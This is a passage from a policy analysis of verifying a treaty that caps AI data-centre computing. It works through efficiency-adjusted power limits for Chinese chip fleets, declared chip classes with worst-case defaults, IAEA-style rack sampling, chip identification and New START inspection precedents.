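| Smuggling at the low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents | 0.85 | −10% |
| Smuggling at the high end, 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.11 | +17% |
| Only 200,000 of the 910C instead of 650,000 | 0.92 | −3% |
| Huawei's forecast 950PRs and 910Cs for 2026 added | 0.92 | −3% |
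| The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong added | 1.03 | +9% |
| All H20s scrapped | 1.22 | +29% |

The dispute over Ascend output matters very little for the factor, though it would be serious for a treaty that limited the number of chips. The 910C's performance per watt is close to the national average, so adding or removing hundreds of thousands of these chips barely changes that average. Smuggling matters more, but even uncertainty by a factor of more than five in the number of smuggled chips makes the average uncertain by only 10 to 17%. If the verifier used 0.95 and the true factor was 1.11, China would have 17% more computing than the treaty credited.

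The largest change comes from the H20s, which use almost a third of the power in the table and perform only 0.37 TFLOPS per watt. If operators scrapped them and divided their power among the other chip types in their present proportions, China's capacity per megawatt would rise by 29%. Import records can't reveal this, because they show which chips entered the country, not which are still in use. Operators have some reason to keep their H20s, whose fast memory suits them to running trained models. But a verifier who relied on a fleet average would need figures for retired chips as well as new ones.

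A national average for China might therefore be accurate to within 10 to 20% when the treaty begins, without inspectors entering any data centre. That is too imprecise for a treaty with a 10% tolerance but may be acceptable for one that allows 25%. The demanding form of Premise 2 fails for a cap on a whole country, because the correction doesn't have to be based on the chips in each facility.

The same data make the problem look worse for a cap on individual sites than the two-chip example did. By rated chip power, a site full of B200s would have 2.4 times the capacity credited to it under China's average efficiency factor, and a site full of H20s would have 61% less than credited. A national limit on Blackwell chips doesn't solve this. The roughly 140,000 smuggled B200s assumed in the table would use about 280 MW if they needed as much power as the chips in GB200 racks. That is a small part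 of China's AI load, but enough to fill two 100 MW sites and most of a third.

An average that is fair today can also become unfair to an honest operator by overstating its capacity later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of power for its computing equipment, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI infers from satellite images, company statements and chip supply that the site runs 910B and 910C chips. A building planned for early 2028 would add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW, or about 270 per megawatt, if Huawei fills it with 950DT chips as Epoch AI assumes. A factor fixed in 2026 would then overstate the whole site's capacity by 19%. Huawei would want a lower factor, and to justify one it would have to give the verifier evidence of which chips it runs.

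## Declared chip mixes

Premise 4 is that a verifier can learn a site's average performance per watt only by learning which chips are there. The operator knows which chips it has and could declare them. A treaty can give owners of less efficient hardware a strong reason to do so by treating all undeclared power as if it fed the most efficient chip available. Confirming a declaration without entering the site is harder, because outside evidence can expose some false declarations but rarely proves that one is true.

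### What the operator would declare

For each site, the operator would declare what share of the power goes to each of a few chip efficiency classes, without giving chip names, counts or serial numbers. A list in the treaty would assign every chip type to a class and give each class one efficiency factor. Any power the operator did not assign to a class would count at the worst-case factor.

Five classes are enough to cover the main Nvidia and Huawei chips. The table uses 16-bit ratings and the power draw of the chips alone, though a real treaty should use whole-system figures.

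| Class | Chips | Range (TFLOPS per watt) | Class factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia H20, V100 | 0.37–0.42 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Atlas 350, Nvidia A100, Ascend 910A | 0.71–0.83 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Ascend 910B, 910C | 0.94–1.07 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Nvidia H100, H800, H200 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | Nvidia B300, B200 | 2.08–2.25 | 2.16 |

Suppose the chips at a site draw 100 MW, with 60% going to class 3 and 40% to class 4. The site's factor is 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 1.41 = 1.16 TFLOPS per watt, so it counts as 116 EFLOPS under the treaty. If all the class 3 chips are 910Cs, the true figure is 121 EFLOPS, or 4% more. If they are all 910Bs, it is 113 EFLOPS, or 3% less.

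No chip in the table differs from its class factor by more than about 8%. Merging classes 2 and 3 would raise the error to 23% for a site full of 910Cs. Five classes are therefore precise enough for a treaty with a 25% tolerance, but under a 10% tolerance they leave almost no room for a misstated share. Drafters could instead set each factor at the top of its class, so that coarse classes never let a site exceed its limit. A site full of Atlas 350 cards would then have 14% less computing than the drafters intended.

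The ranking of the chip classes depends on what the treaty measures. Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency* cites a *Financial Times* figure that Chinese chips are 30 to 50% less power-efficient than the H20. But the Ascend 910C's rated 16-bit performance per watt is almost three times the H20's. The newspaper's figure probably reflects running trained models, which suits the H20's fast memory. A treaty that measured efficiency on that work would rank the H20 above the Ascend chips.

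### Why owners of weaker chips would declare them

Suppose each site has a limit of 54 EFLOPS and GB200 racks set the worst-case default. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A site whose operator declares nothing may draw 43 MW, the power at which GB200 racks reach the limit.
2. The owner of a GB200 site gains nothing from a declaration, because 43 MW is already the correct allowance.
3. A CloudMatrix site has only 23 EFLOPS at 43 MW. If the owner proves what it runs, it may draw 100 MW and have the full 54 EFLOPS.
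4. By chip ratings, an H100 does about 63% as much per watt as the best Blackwell chip, so proof could raise an H100 site's allowance by up to about 60%.
5. The remaining silent sites either run the best chips or belong to owners who value secrecy more than the extra power. The verifier doesn't need to know which, because the default cannot understate their computing.

A site that doesn't declare its chip mix loses the fraction 1 − 1/k of its permitted computing, where k is the ratio of the best chip's efficiency to that of the site's own chips. The loss is 57% for CloudMatrix, but only 8% for a site full of B300s if the B200 is the best chip.

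A state might accept a 57% loss at a military site rather than declare its chips. If the cap applies to each site separately, an operator who needs less than 43 MW loses nothing by not declaring. Extra power is also useless to an operator who can't get the chips to use it, and Trivium China (2025) describes China as having abundant power but too few advanced chips. If China's national cap exceeded what its chips could use, a lower factor would give Beijing no reason to disclose anything.

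The rule also rewards false declarations. At a site where GB200 racks use 20% of the power and CloudMatrix systems use the rest, the operator could draw 43 MW by declaring nothing, about 80 MW by proving the true mix, and 100 MW by claiming to have only CloudMatrix systems. The default gives owners a reason to declare a mix, but only the standard of proof keeps them from declaring a false one.

Another objection is that the burden falls mainly on China. American operators with current Nvidia hardware would get the right allowance without proving anything, while Chinese operators would have to open their records or accept less than half the computing. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. A default factor is milder, because an operator that declares nothing breaks no rule and loses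 only megawatts, but China could still see it as a penalty for having weaker chips.

### How the EU's carbon border rules work

The European Union already uses a default of this kind in its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), which charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement and some other goods for the greenhouse gases released in making them abroad. To calculate those emissions, an importer can use either the plant's actual emissions, which an accredited verifier must check, or a default value, which needs no verifier.

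The default is the exporting country's average emissions per tonne for that type of product, plus a mark-up. If the country has no reliable data, the default is based on the average for the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne. The mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, according to Eurometal's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*. Fertilisers have a mark-up of only 1%, which S&P Global reports is meant to avoid price increases.

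According to the European Commission text reproduced in Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2025), importers should not be able to use a default value lower than their goods' actual emissions. Defaults therefore include a mark-up to cover plants that pollute more than their country's average, which the Commission based on how much emissions vary among plants in the EU. If a manufacturer cannot identify the country where an input was made, that input gets the value of the highest-emitting country. Otherwise, a manufacturer with a high-emitting supplier could claim not to know where the input came from. A power-cap treaty could similarly count unidentified chips as the most efficient type.

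The incentive can be large. A steel buyer quoted in Bolotova's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* expected carbon costs of over €200 per tonne on Indian steel that had recently sold for about $510. Another buyer said high defaults were meant to push countries to report and verify their emissions. Nobody yet knows how well this works, since importers' first annual declarations are not due until September 2027.

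A default based on a national average would be too weak for computing. China's average was about 0.95 TFLOPS per watt at the end of 2025, according to the rough estimate in the previous section. A 30% mark-up raises that to 1.24, but a site full of B200s would still have 1.8 times as much computing as it was credited with under the treaty, so its owner would not declare its chips.

Drafters could fix this by recalculating the default using only the sites that have not proved their mix. If every owner of H20s and A100s proved their mix, the average for the remaining chips would rise from 0.95 to 1.27. Owners of 910Bs and 910Cs would then gain by proving theirs, which would raise the average to 1.66. Economists call this unravelling. A worst-case default reaches the same result in one step, and the verifier does not have to estimate an average.

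The carbon rules are less encouraging about access. The regulation requires a visit to the plant unless specific criteria for a waiver are met. Under the detailed rules, the visit must be physical in the first year and can be virtual later under certain conditions (Accountancy Europe, 2026). The verifier's report must also include how much of each product the plant made and, for complex goods, the quantity of each input. An exporter who wants a lower value therefore has to let a verifier into the plant and reveal much more than one emissions figure. This supports the default rule but also premise 4.

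Manufacturers can use actual values for some inputs and defaults for others, according to The National Law Review. A data-centre operator could likewise prove which chips are in one hall and accept the worst-case factor for another.

Defaults also need a way to correct mistakes. Europalov's *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme* (2026) records that the European Commission amended its tables of default values for the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism in July 2026 because copying errors had left out some values. For some goods from Albania, Zambia, Zimbabwe and a few other countries, importers had faced a fallback value equal to or higher than the correct one. The correction applied retroactively, but a retroactive correction could not restore computing that a data centre had lost while its allowance was too low.

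### Testing a declaration from outside

A verifier could compare a declaration with the building, the operator's purchases and the country's chip supply. Each comparison can catch certain lies.

Rack power density distinguishes GB200 racks, at 145 kW, from CloudMatrix racks, which average 35 kW. But a rack of four servers with eight H100s each would draw roughly 32 kW, so a low density is no evidence that the chips are Ascends. Cabinets for Huawei's Atlas 950 have 100 kW power supplies, so a high density is weaker evidence of Nvidia hardware than it was in 2025. An outsider would also have to estimate density from the site's power and floor area, and an operator could lower the estimate by spacing out the racks.

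Cooling is similarly limited as evidence of a site's chip mix. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks need liquid cooling, so a site without it probably has none of them. It could still have Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers, which can be air-cooled. A site with liquid cooling could hold either Nvidia racks or Atlas 950 cabinets.

A data hall's construction date limits which chips it can hold only if the operator never refits it. A hall filled in 2021 and not refitted since cannot hold H100s, which came out in 2022. A new hall can hold any available chip unless a national rule restricts what its owner may install.

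Procurement records are more specific. In November 2026, Bloomberg found evidence of a GB300 NVL72 rack and a GB200 server in a Shanghai data centre, although US rules restrict exports of both to China. The evidence came from financial documents, according to GSMinfo's *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*. The owner had used the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million), and the server appeared in papers for a separate 90 million yuan deal. Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, reports that Bloomberg also traced a GB300 rack to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server maker.

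Documents like these could disprove a claim that a site runs only Ascend chips. They are much weaker evidence of quantity, and a single rack is far fewer than the roughly 53 that would put a 100 MW site 10% over its limit. An operator who pays cash or buys through a shell company may leave no such documents.

Careless operators sometimes reveal their hardware over the internet. In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 4,724 Nvidia chips at network addresses that appeared to be in China, using monitoring software that anyone could read. The software disclosed each chip's exact model and a unique identifier, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). The sample included 374 Blackwell chips, 32 of them B300s. Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* links the B300s to the network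 of China Telecom, a state-owned company.

Lava warned that traffic from hardware elsewhere can pass through China. Even if every location is right, the sample is tiny and includes only operators who left their monitoring open, which anyone hiding chips from a treaty verifier would close. Nvidia responded to the findings that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than 0.5%, very little compared with China's domestic computing, but that figure is little help in estimating diversion that nobody has prosecuted.

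Supply totals, by contrast, show how many chips there are but not where they are. If operators declare more Ascend power than the country's Ascend chips could use, some declarations must be false. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports an expected 1.6 million Huawei chips in 2026. At CloudMatrix's 1.46 kW per chip, they would use about 2,300 MW. A 25% error in the number of chips would leave about 580 MW unexplained, enough for 290,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 racks, which is twice the number of smuggled B200s assumed in the previous section.

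By the same article's forecast, about 1 million chips will come from Alibaba and Baidu and 300,000 from Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. These chips need their own classes because not every domestic chip is an Ascend. Chinese companies also bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to the article. Verifiers would have to exclude the hardware that Chinese firms rent overseas, which supplies roughly 30% of those firms' AI computing by an estimate in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

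Premise 4 mostly holds for a single site. A verifier can reject a declaration because of a loan document or an impossible national total. But a site with low rack density, no liquid cooling and plausible purchase records could still run a mix of 910Cs and H100s, and an outside observer could not determine the share of each.

### Chinese rules that depend on chip type

Chinese authorities already have reason to know which chips a site runs. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. Sites with Nvidia or other foreign chips do not qualify. Technology companies had complained that domestic chips raised their power costs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour.

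A second policy restricts hardware. In November 2025, two sources told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding must use only domestic AI chips. China Economic Review's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Constantin (2026) reports in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that, by June 2026, China was also drafting a five-year, $295 billion plan for a national data-centre network with 80% domestic technology.

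Local officials need some record of the chips at each site to apply these rules. None of the reports describes how officials check which chips a site has. The records may also be too simple for calculating a treaty's efficiency factor, which depends on each chip class's share of the power. A subsidy office only needs to know whether a site uses any foreign chips.

The subsidy gives provincial governments a reason to look for false claims, since the discount costs money. If the full price is 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a site that draws 100 MW all year saves 350 million yuan, or about $49 million. But an operator with hidden Nvidia chips has a reason to tell both authorities that it has only domestic chips, because it would get cheaper electricity from the province and a larger allowance under the treaty. Agreement between the two declarations would therefore be weak evidence that they are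 true.

A foreign verifier would also depend on the inspected party to hand over genuine records. The Chinese government could keep one set for its own subsidy offices and prepare another for the verifier. Checking samples of original bills, payments and site reports would make this harder, though not impossible, because officials would have to falsify many matching documents.

### What each side would reveal

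A declaration could expose smuggling. For a site in mainland China, declaring any power in class 5 would come close to admitting it, since US rules bar Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China without a licence. Class 4 is more ambiguous because it contains legally imported H800s and H200s as well as smuggled H100s. Sellers and buyers both have a lot of money at risk. The US smuggling case against Supermicro employees involves about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). A B300 rack that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China (Tom's Hardware).

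Declarations would also reveal China's chip output, even without chip counts. If China declared 2,000 MW of CloudMatrix systems, dividing by 1.46 kW per chip would give about 1.4 million chips. Repeated declarations would show how fast that number was growing. The growth may be large in 2027, because Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. Tencent is considering moving as much as half, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. US officials could use such figures to judge whether their export controls were working and where to tighten them.

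Both countries might worry about revealing the location of their best clusters, which would be obvious targets for espionage or sabotage. Leaving a site's chips undeclared offers less protection than it seems to, because once most owners of weaker chips have declared them, a large site with no declaration probably runs the best hardware. This affects American sites too, although their owners never have to file a declaration.

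The default factor can protect some secrets. The operator of the mixed site could prove that 80% of its power feeds CloudMatrix systems and say nothing about the other 20%. The treaty would apply the GB200 factor to the undeclared part, which does contain GB200s, so the operator would get the correct allowance of about 80 MW without revealing that it has Nvidia hardware. As far as outsiders could tell, the undeclared hall might contain Ascends that the owner preferred not to show. That explanation is believable only if some owners do leave halls of Ascends undeclared, and each of them would give up computing to do so.

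Publishing only a site's final factor would hide more about its chips. A site full of class 3 chips has a factor of 1.00, and so does a site with 65% of its power in class 1 and 35% in class 5. The verifier would know the second site's computing capacity without knowing that it had Blackwell chips. However, this would weaken the check on the country as a whole, because the verifier could no longer compare declared Ascend power with Ascend production.

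An amnesty would deal with smuggled chips more directly. The US government could promise not to use declarations as evidence in export-control cases and let chips already in China stay there. A minimal declaration makes this easier because it contains no serial numbers that investigators could trace to a seller. The amnesty would need a cut-off date to avoid encouraging more smuggling. The government would still have to accept that some buyers had benefited from breaking its rules, and Chinese operators would have to trust that a later administration would keep the promise.

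Operators could also keep the details sealed. Baker and colleagues prefer declarations that use confidentiality-preserving technology, and Scher and colleagues concede that verifying their own proposed agreement risks leaking sensitive information. For chip mixes, a simple cryptographic method would work in four steps:

1. The operator lists every rack with its efficiency class and power, and adds a long random number to each entry.
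2. A computer turns each entry into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the entry. The operator gives the verifier all the hashes.
3. The verifier chooses some racks at random, and the operator reveals the entries for those racks only.
4. The verifier recalculates the hashes to confirm that the operator has not changed the entries since step 1, then checks the racks themselves.

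The random number is needed because, with only five classes, the verifier could otherwise hash every plausible entry and find the match. A 100 MW CloudMatrix site has about 2,900 racks, so opening 100 entries would leave more than 96% of the list secret. The hashes stop the operator from rewriting the list after learning which racks the verifier has chosen, but they cannot show that the original entries were true, so someone has to examine the chosen racks.

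## Spot checks of what a facility runs

Inspectors can test a site's declared chip mix by examining a few dozen racks that the verifier chooses, even if the site has thousands. Premise 5 is that learning which chips a site runs takes the same access and effort as verifying its inventory. Sampling answers the claim about effort but not the claim about access, because inspectors still need the right to enter any room that draws power.

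### How many racks inspectors must check

Suppose an operator declares that a site runs only CloudMatrix systems, but more efficient chips secretly use a share s of its metered power. Inspectors pick a rack at random, with a chance proportional to the power it draws. The chance that they land on a genuine Ascend rack, and so notice nothing, is 1 − s. If they pick n racks independently, the chance that every pick misses the hidden chips is

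(1 − s)ⁿ

The hidden chips raise the site's capacity by the fraction s(k − 1), so a 10% excess requires s = 0.1 ÷ (k − 1). For a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden rack, the expression above must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − s)

| Efficiency ratio k | Hidden share of power that gives a 10% excess | Racks for a 95% chance of detection | Racks for 90% | Racks for 50% |
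|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 7.7% | 38 | 29 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 119 | 91 | 28 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 269 | 207 | 63 |

The first row uses the efficiency gap between CloudMatrix and GB200 racks, and the second is close to the highest estimate for Huawei's newer servers. No current Huawei and Nvidia systems differ by as much as the third row in efficiency based on 16-bit ratings, but later Nvidia generations could widen the gap that far. For 95% detection, the number of racks to check is roughly 3(k − 1) divided by the tolerated excess, so inspectors need to check more racks if the efficiency gap is wider and fewer if the treaty tolerates a larger excess. With a 25% tolerance, the three samples shrink to 15, 47 and 107 racks.

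The size of the site doesn't appear in the formula. Thirty-eight racks are enough whether a site draws 10 MW or 1,000 MW, because the treaty tolerates a percentage rather than a fixed number of chips. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as informative in a large country as in a small one. But the same 3,800 hidden Blackwell chips would use only 0.77% of the power at a 1,000 MW site, so the verifier would have to sample 388 racks to find them.

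To pick racks in proportion to power, the verifier can list every rack with its average metered draw, lay the figures end to end on a line 100 MW long, and choose random points on the line. A GB200 rack at 145 kW is then about four times as likely to be chosen as a CloudMatrix rack at 35 kW. The hidden chips in the first row would fill 53 GB200 racks, which is 7.7% of the power but only about 2% of the racks. If every rack were equally likely to be chosen, inspectors would need to check about 150 racks instead of 38.

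An operator could also mix chips within a rack. To account for this, inspectors can choose one server from each selected rack, again with probability proportional to its power draw. This amounts to picking watts at random and checking which hardware uses them.

### Why the meter keeps the sample small

A sample of 38 racks can show that a site runs almost nothing but Ascend chips, but not how many it has. Without a power meter, inspectors would have to count the racks in every hall to work out the site's capacity. If a meter shows that the site draws 100 MW, they can multiply that by the CloudMatrix factor to get 54 EFLOPS.

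A full count would be much more work. A 100 MW site holds about 50,000 GPUs if it runs GB200 racks, or 69,000 Ascend chips in about 2,860 racks if it runs CloudMatrix. If a team needs half an hour to open and identify one server, checking 38 servers would take 19 hours. Checking one server in each of the 2,860 CloudMatrix racks would take about 180 eight-hour days and still leave most of the chips unchecked.

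A verifier can also sample from a chip inventory, as Scher and Thiergart propose. But that sample tests only whether the listed chips exist, so it can't catch a chip that the operator left off the list. If the verifier samples from metered power instead, the sample can include anything that is switched on, whether or not it is listed.

A declaration shrinks the sample further at mixed sites. Suppose an operator says that GB200 racks use half of a site's power and CloudMatrix systems the other half. Without a declaration, the verifier would have to estimate the GB200 share to within about 13 percentage points to keep the capacity error within 10%, which takes a sample of about 60 racks at 95% confidence. If the operator has declared each rack, inspectors can ignore the ones declared as GB200, since nobody gains by overstating efficiency. Capacity could then exceed the declared level by 10%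 only if hidden Nvidia chips used a quarter of the power in the racks declared as CloudMatrix, and 11 checks would probably find one.

The saving is larger still for a cap on a whole country. Take a country with 23 CloudMatrix sites of 100 MW each. If every site has its own limit, inspectors must check 38 racks at each, or 874 altogether. If only the national total matters, 38 racks picked at random across the country are enough, though inspectors would probably still have to visit about 19 of the 23 sites. But if an operator secretly filled one site with GB200 racks, the smaller sample would miss that site about 18% of the time.

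### How the IAEA calculates its samples

Nuclear inspectors have used almost the same arithmetic for decades. The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, gives the number of items to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the group, β is the acceptable chance of missing a violation, and D is the smallest number of falsified items that would add up to a violation. For a 100 MW site with 2,860 racks of equal power, D is 220 and the formula gives 39 racks. It gives 37 for a 10 MW site and 39 for a 1,000 MW site.

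The small difference from 38 arises because the formula is an approximation. The IAEA (1982) derived it in a technical manual and warned that it overestimates the number of items to check when the falsified ones are a noticeable part of the group. The manual's more precise version gives 38. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* reports a similarly small difference for nuclear inspections, where the exact calculation saves at most three items in every relevant case.

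The manual's worked example needs a much larger sample. A fuel plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting that 1,500 kg is missing. An operator could take that much by emptying 75 containers, so the inspectors have to check 470. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a fixed quantity of material, however large the plant is. A power cap with a percentage tolerance is easier to check because the amount inspectors must detect grows with the facility.

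Another result in the manual applies to an operator who spreads hidden chips thinly over many halls. If inspectors size the sample in each group as though the whole violation were there, the overall chance of missing it stays at the intended level however the operator divides it up. In the manual's three examples of spreading 1,500 kg over seven groups, the chance of missing all of it is between 4.3% and 4.9%. For a data centre with five 20 MW halls, this means checking eight racks in each hall, or 40 in total.

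The standard formula also assumes that every item weighs the same. Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is rarely exactly true, and they examine how to adjust the sample. Racks differ in power much more than similar fuel containers differ in weight, so it's better to draw them by power.

Two other IAEA practices apply to data centres. The agency separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of recognising it. If inspectors recognise a disguised Nvidia server only 80% of the time, they need to check 48 racks instead of 38, and if the disguise always works, no sample is large enough. The agency also draws a second sample when it finds a falsified item in the first. A single GB200 rack raises the capacity of a 100 MW site by only about 0.2%, so finding one shows that the declaration is false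 but not that the site is over its limit. The second sample would show how much is hidden.

IAEA inspectors often plan for less than a 95% chance of detection, and the agency's glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common levels. Lower levels can make sense when inspectors visit repeatedly. Checking nine racks gives about a 50% chance of catching a 10% excess at k = 2.3, and four such visits in a year raise that chance to about 94%, provided the operator keeps the hidden chips in place.

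### What the sample depends on

The formula is valid only if a spot check is as likely to select the hidden chips as their power use implies, and an operator can prevent this in several ways.

The operator must not influence the selection of racks. The inspected state, in turn, may fear that inspectors will only pretend to choose at random and will head for its most sensitive hall. To prevent either side from steering the choice, each can write down a secret number. They then reveal the numbers at the same moment and use the sum to choose the racks. The power figures should come from meter records for the weeks before the visit, because an operator could switch off suspicious racks on the day.

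Inspectors also need access to every room that draws power. If the operator may close off rooms that use 8% of the power, all the hidden chips in the first row of the table could be in them, and checking more racks elsewhere would not find them. A treaty could still allow closed rooms by counting their power at the worst-case factor. The operator of a 100 MW CloudMatrix site who closed off 8 MW would then have to cut the site's total power to about 90 MW, which is a tolerable reduction for keeping one hall secret.

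Notice has to be short enough that nobody can move racks in time. IAEA inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of routine visits to facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but they may make some visits without notice. The agency can also visit several facilities at once to stop operators from lending each other material that inspectors would then count twice. Data centres have the reverse problem, since an operator might lend a neighbour genuine Ascend racks for the day. But unplugging and moving dozens of racks takes time, and the meters at both sites would record the change.

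Operators of fuel fabrication plants send regular declarations to a "mailbox" before they know when inspectors will come, so they can't alter the records once they learn of an inspection. The sealed list of racks from the previous section would serve the same purpose.

The last condition is that inspectors can detect changes between visits. If they come on four random days a year, an operator who installs efficient chips for half the year has about a 94% chance of being visited during that time, but one who installs them for only 30 days has a 29% chance. The seals and cameras used at nuclear facilities would make such short-term changes easier to detect. Rack-level meters would help too, because replacing a rack interrupts its power. Staff could also report violations. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and well precedented, though how well they work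 depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are. It would be difficult to install 53 racks without many people knowing.

### Identifying a chip

Inspectors could probably tell Nvidia and Huawei hardware apart most of the time by looking at the rack, since the servers, connectors and circuit boards differ. That is enough to catch careless cheating. A determined operator might put Nvidia chips in other housings, so inspectors should open at least some of the chosen servers, remove the heat sink or cooling plate and look at the chips.

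The quickest evidence to check is the marking on the chip's package, which usually includes a part number, but markings are also the easiest to fake. The package's dimensions, its electrical contacts and the number of memory stacks around the processor are harder to alter. Inside the package is the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, and its size rules out many models. An H100 has one die of 814 mm², whereas the Ascend 910C has two of about 665 mm² each. The A100's die, at 826 mm², is too close in size to the H100's to tell the two apart this way, so inspectors would compare the layout of the circuits with a reference sample, a chip of known type that the verifier has already examined in its own laboratory. X-ray or infrared images can show much of a package's structure without destroying it.

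Some chips with very different ratings have the same die. Nvidia made the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 and disabled much of it, so an inspector could not tell the two apart by imaging the die. This could come up often because H20s are common in China. The memory gives some evidence, and Nvidia could look up a sampled chip's internal identifier in its production records. A treaty could count any such chip as an H100 unless Nvidia confirmed that it was an H20. The verifier would then see identifiers for the sampled chips but wouldn't need them for the whole site.

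The same question arises with the Ascend 950, which Huawei also sells with fewer active cores, and a verifier has less reason to trust Huawei's word about a Chinese site. The safe course is to rate each die as the fastest version anyone has made from it.

Inspectors could usefully divide the work by the IAEA's distinction between gross, partial and bias defects. A gross defect is an item that is almost entirely false, such as a rack full of undeclared GPUs, which inspectors may be able to find just by looking inside the cabinet. A partial defect would be a few undeclared servers among genuine ones, which inspectors can find by opening a server. A bias defect is a small falsification, such as a chip that runs slightly faster than its rating, which only laboratory tests would show. The IAEA checks most of a sample with quick methods and as few items as possible with the most precise one. Inspectors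 could likewise look inside all 38 racks, remove the cooling from one chip in each, and take two or three chips away for testing.

None of this requires running the operator's software. The operator can switch off the chosen server and remove its storage drives before inspectors touch it, to protect its models, data and code. The operator loses the use of that server for a few hours and may want compensation if a chip breaks.

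### The weakness of benchmarks

Running a benchmark on the chosen racks without opening the servers shows only the minimum efficiency of the hardware, and an operator under an adjusted cap wants a low score.

A benchmark can prove that a site's chips are better than declared, but not that they are as weak as declared. If an operator declares CloudMatrix systems and the test gives 0.54 PFLOPS per kilowatt, the result matches what a CloudMatrix system should achieve at its rated speed, but a GB200 rack limited to less than half of its potential would give the same result. The operator controls the cooling, the settings and much of the software, so inspectors can't assume that they are seeing the hardware at its best. A score of 1.0 would show that the declaration was false, because no CloudMatrix system can reach it.

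Benchmarks are reliable when the verifier controls the machine. Inspectors could buy or remove one chip of each type, test it in their own laboratory under the best settings they can find, and use the result as the rating for every chip of that type. At the data centre, they would then only have to identify each chip's type.

Supercomputer owners already measure performance per watt from samples for the Green500 list, which ranks the world's leading supercomputers by energy efficiency. They want a high score, whereas a facility under an efficiency-adjusted power cap would want a low one. TOP500's measurement rules allow three levels of quality. At Levels 1 and 2, the owner measures the power of part of the machine and extrapolates to the rest. Level 3 covers the whole machine.

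The part of a system that must be measured has grown. Level 1 required measuring 1/64 of the system or 1 kW, whichever was greater (Scogland, 2014, *Re-Visiting Power Measurement for the Green500*). By 2021 it required the largest of 2 kW, a tenth of the system or 15 nodes, where a node is roughly one server (Bates, Feng and colleagues, 2021, *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions*). Level 2 required the largest of 10 kW, an eighth of the system or 15 nodes.

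The change reflects a real source of error, because nodes with identical parts draw different amounts of power, partly due to temperature and the way processors adjust their clock speed. A few nodes can therefore be unrepresentative, but averaging over more nodes quickly reduces the error. If the power of individual nodes typically varied by 3%, the average of 15 random nodes would typically be off by only 0.8%, which is far too small to obscure the difference between a CloudMatrix system and a GB200 rack.

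A tenth of a 100 MW site would be about 286 racks, many more than the 38 in the first row of the table. The Green500 needs the larger fraction because it compares machines whose scores may differ by a few per cent, while treaty inspectors are looking for chips more than twice as efficient as they should be. It matters more for the treaty that even willing owners rarely measure everything. Bates and colleagues count 182 systems with measured power figures among the 500 on the June 2021 list, and only 14 of those measurements were at Level 3.

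However, the Green500 is not evidence that sampling works against a cheat, because owners take the measurements themselves and a dishonest one could easily pick favourable nodes. A treaty would have to prevent the operator from choosing which nodes are measured.

### New START's inspections and how they ended

Under New START, the United States and Russia accepted random checks on far more sensitive equipment than AI chips. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them (Type One) at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight (Type Two) at places with only non-deployed equipment. START I had allowed 28 a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each New START inspection covered more. A Type One inspection combined two kinds of check that had needed separate inspections under START I.

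New START inspectors counted warheads by spot check. They arrived at short notice, chose one missile at the base and counted the warheads on it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). This was meant to deter each side from loading any missile with more warheads than it had declared. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each missile also had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the declared data.

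By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia had used 12, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, an official tally.

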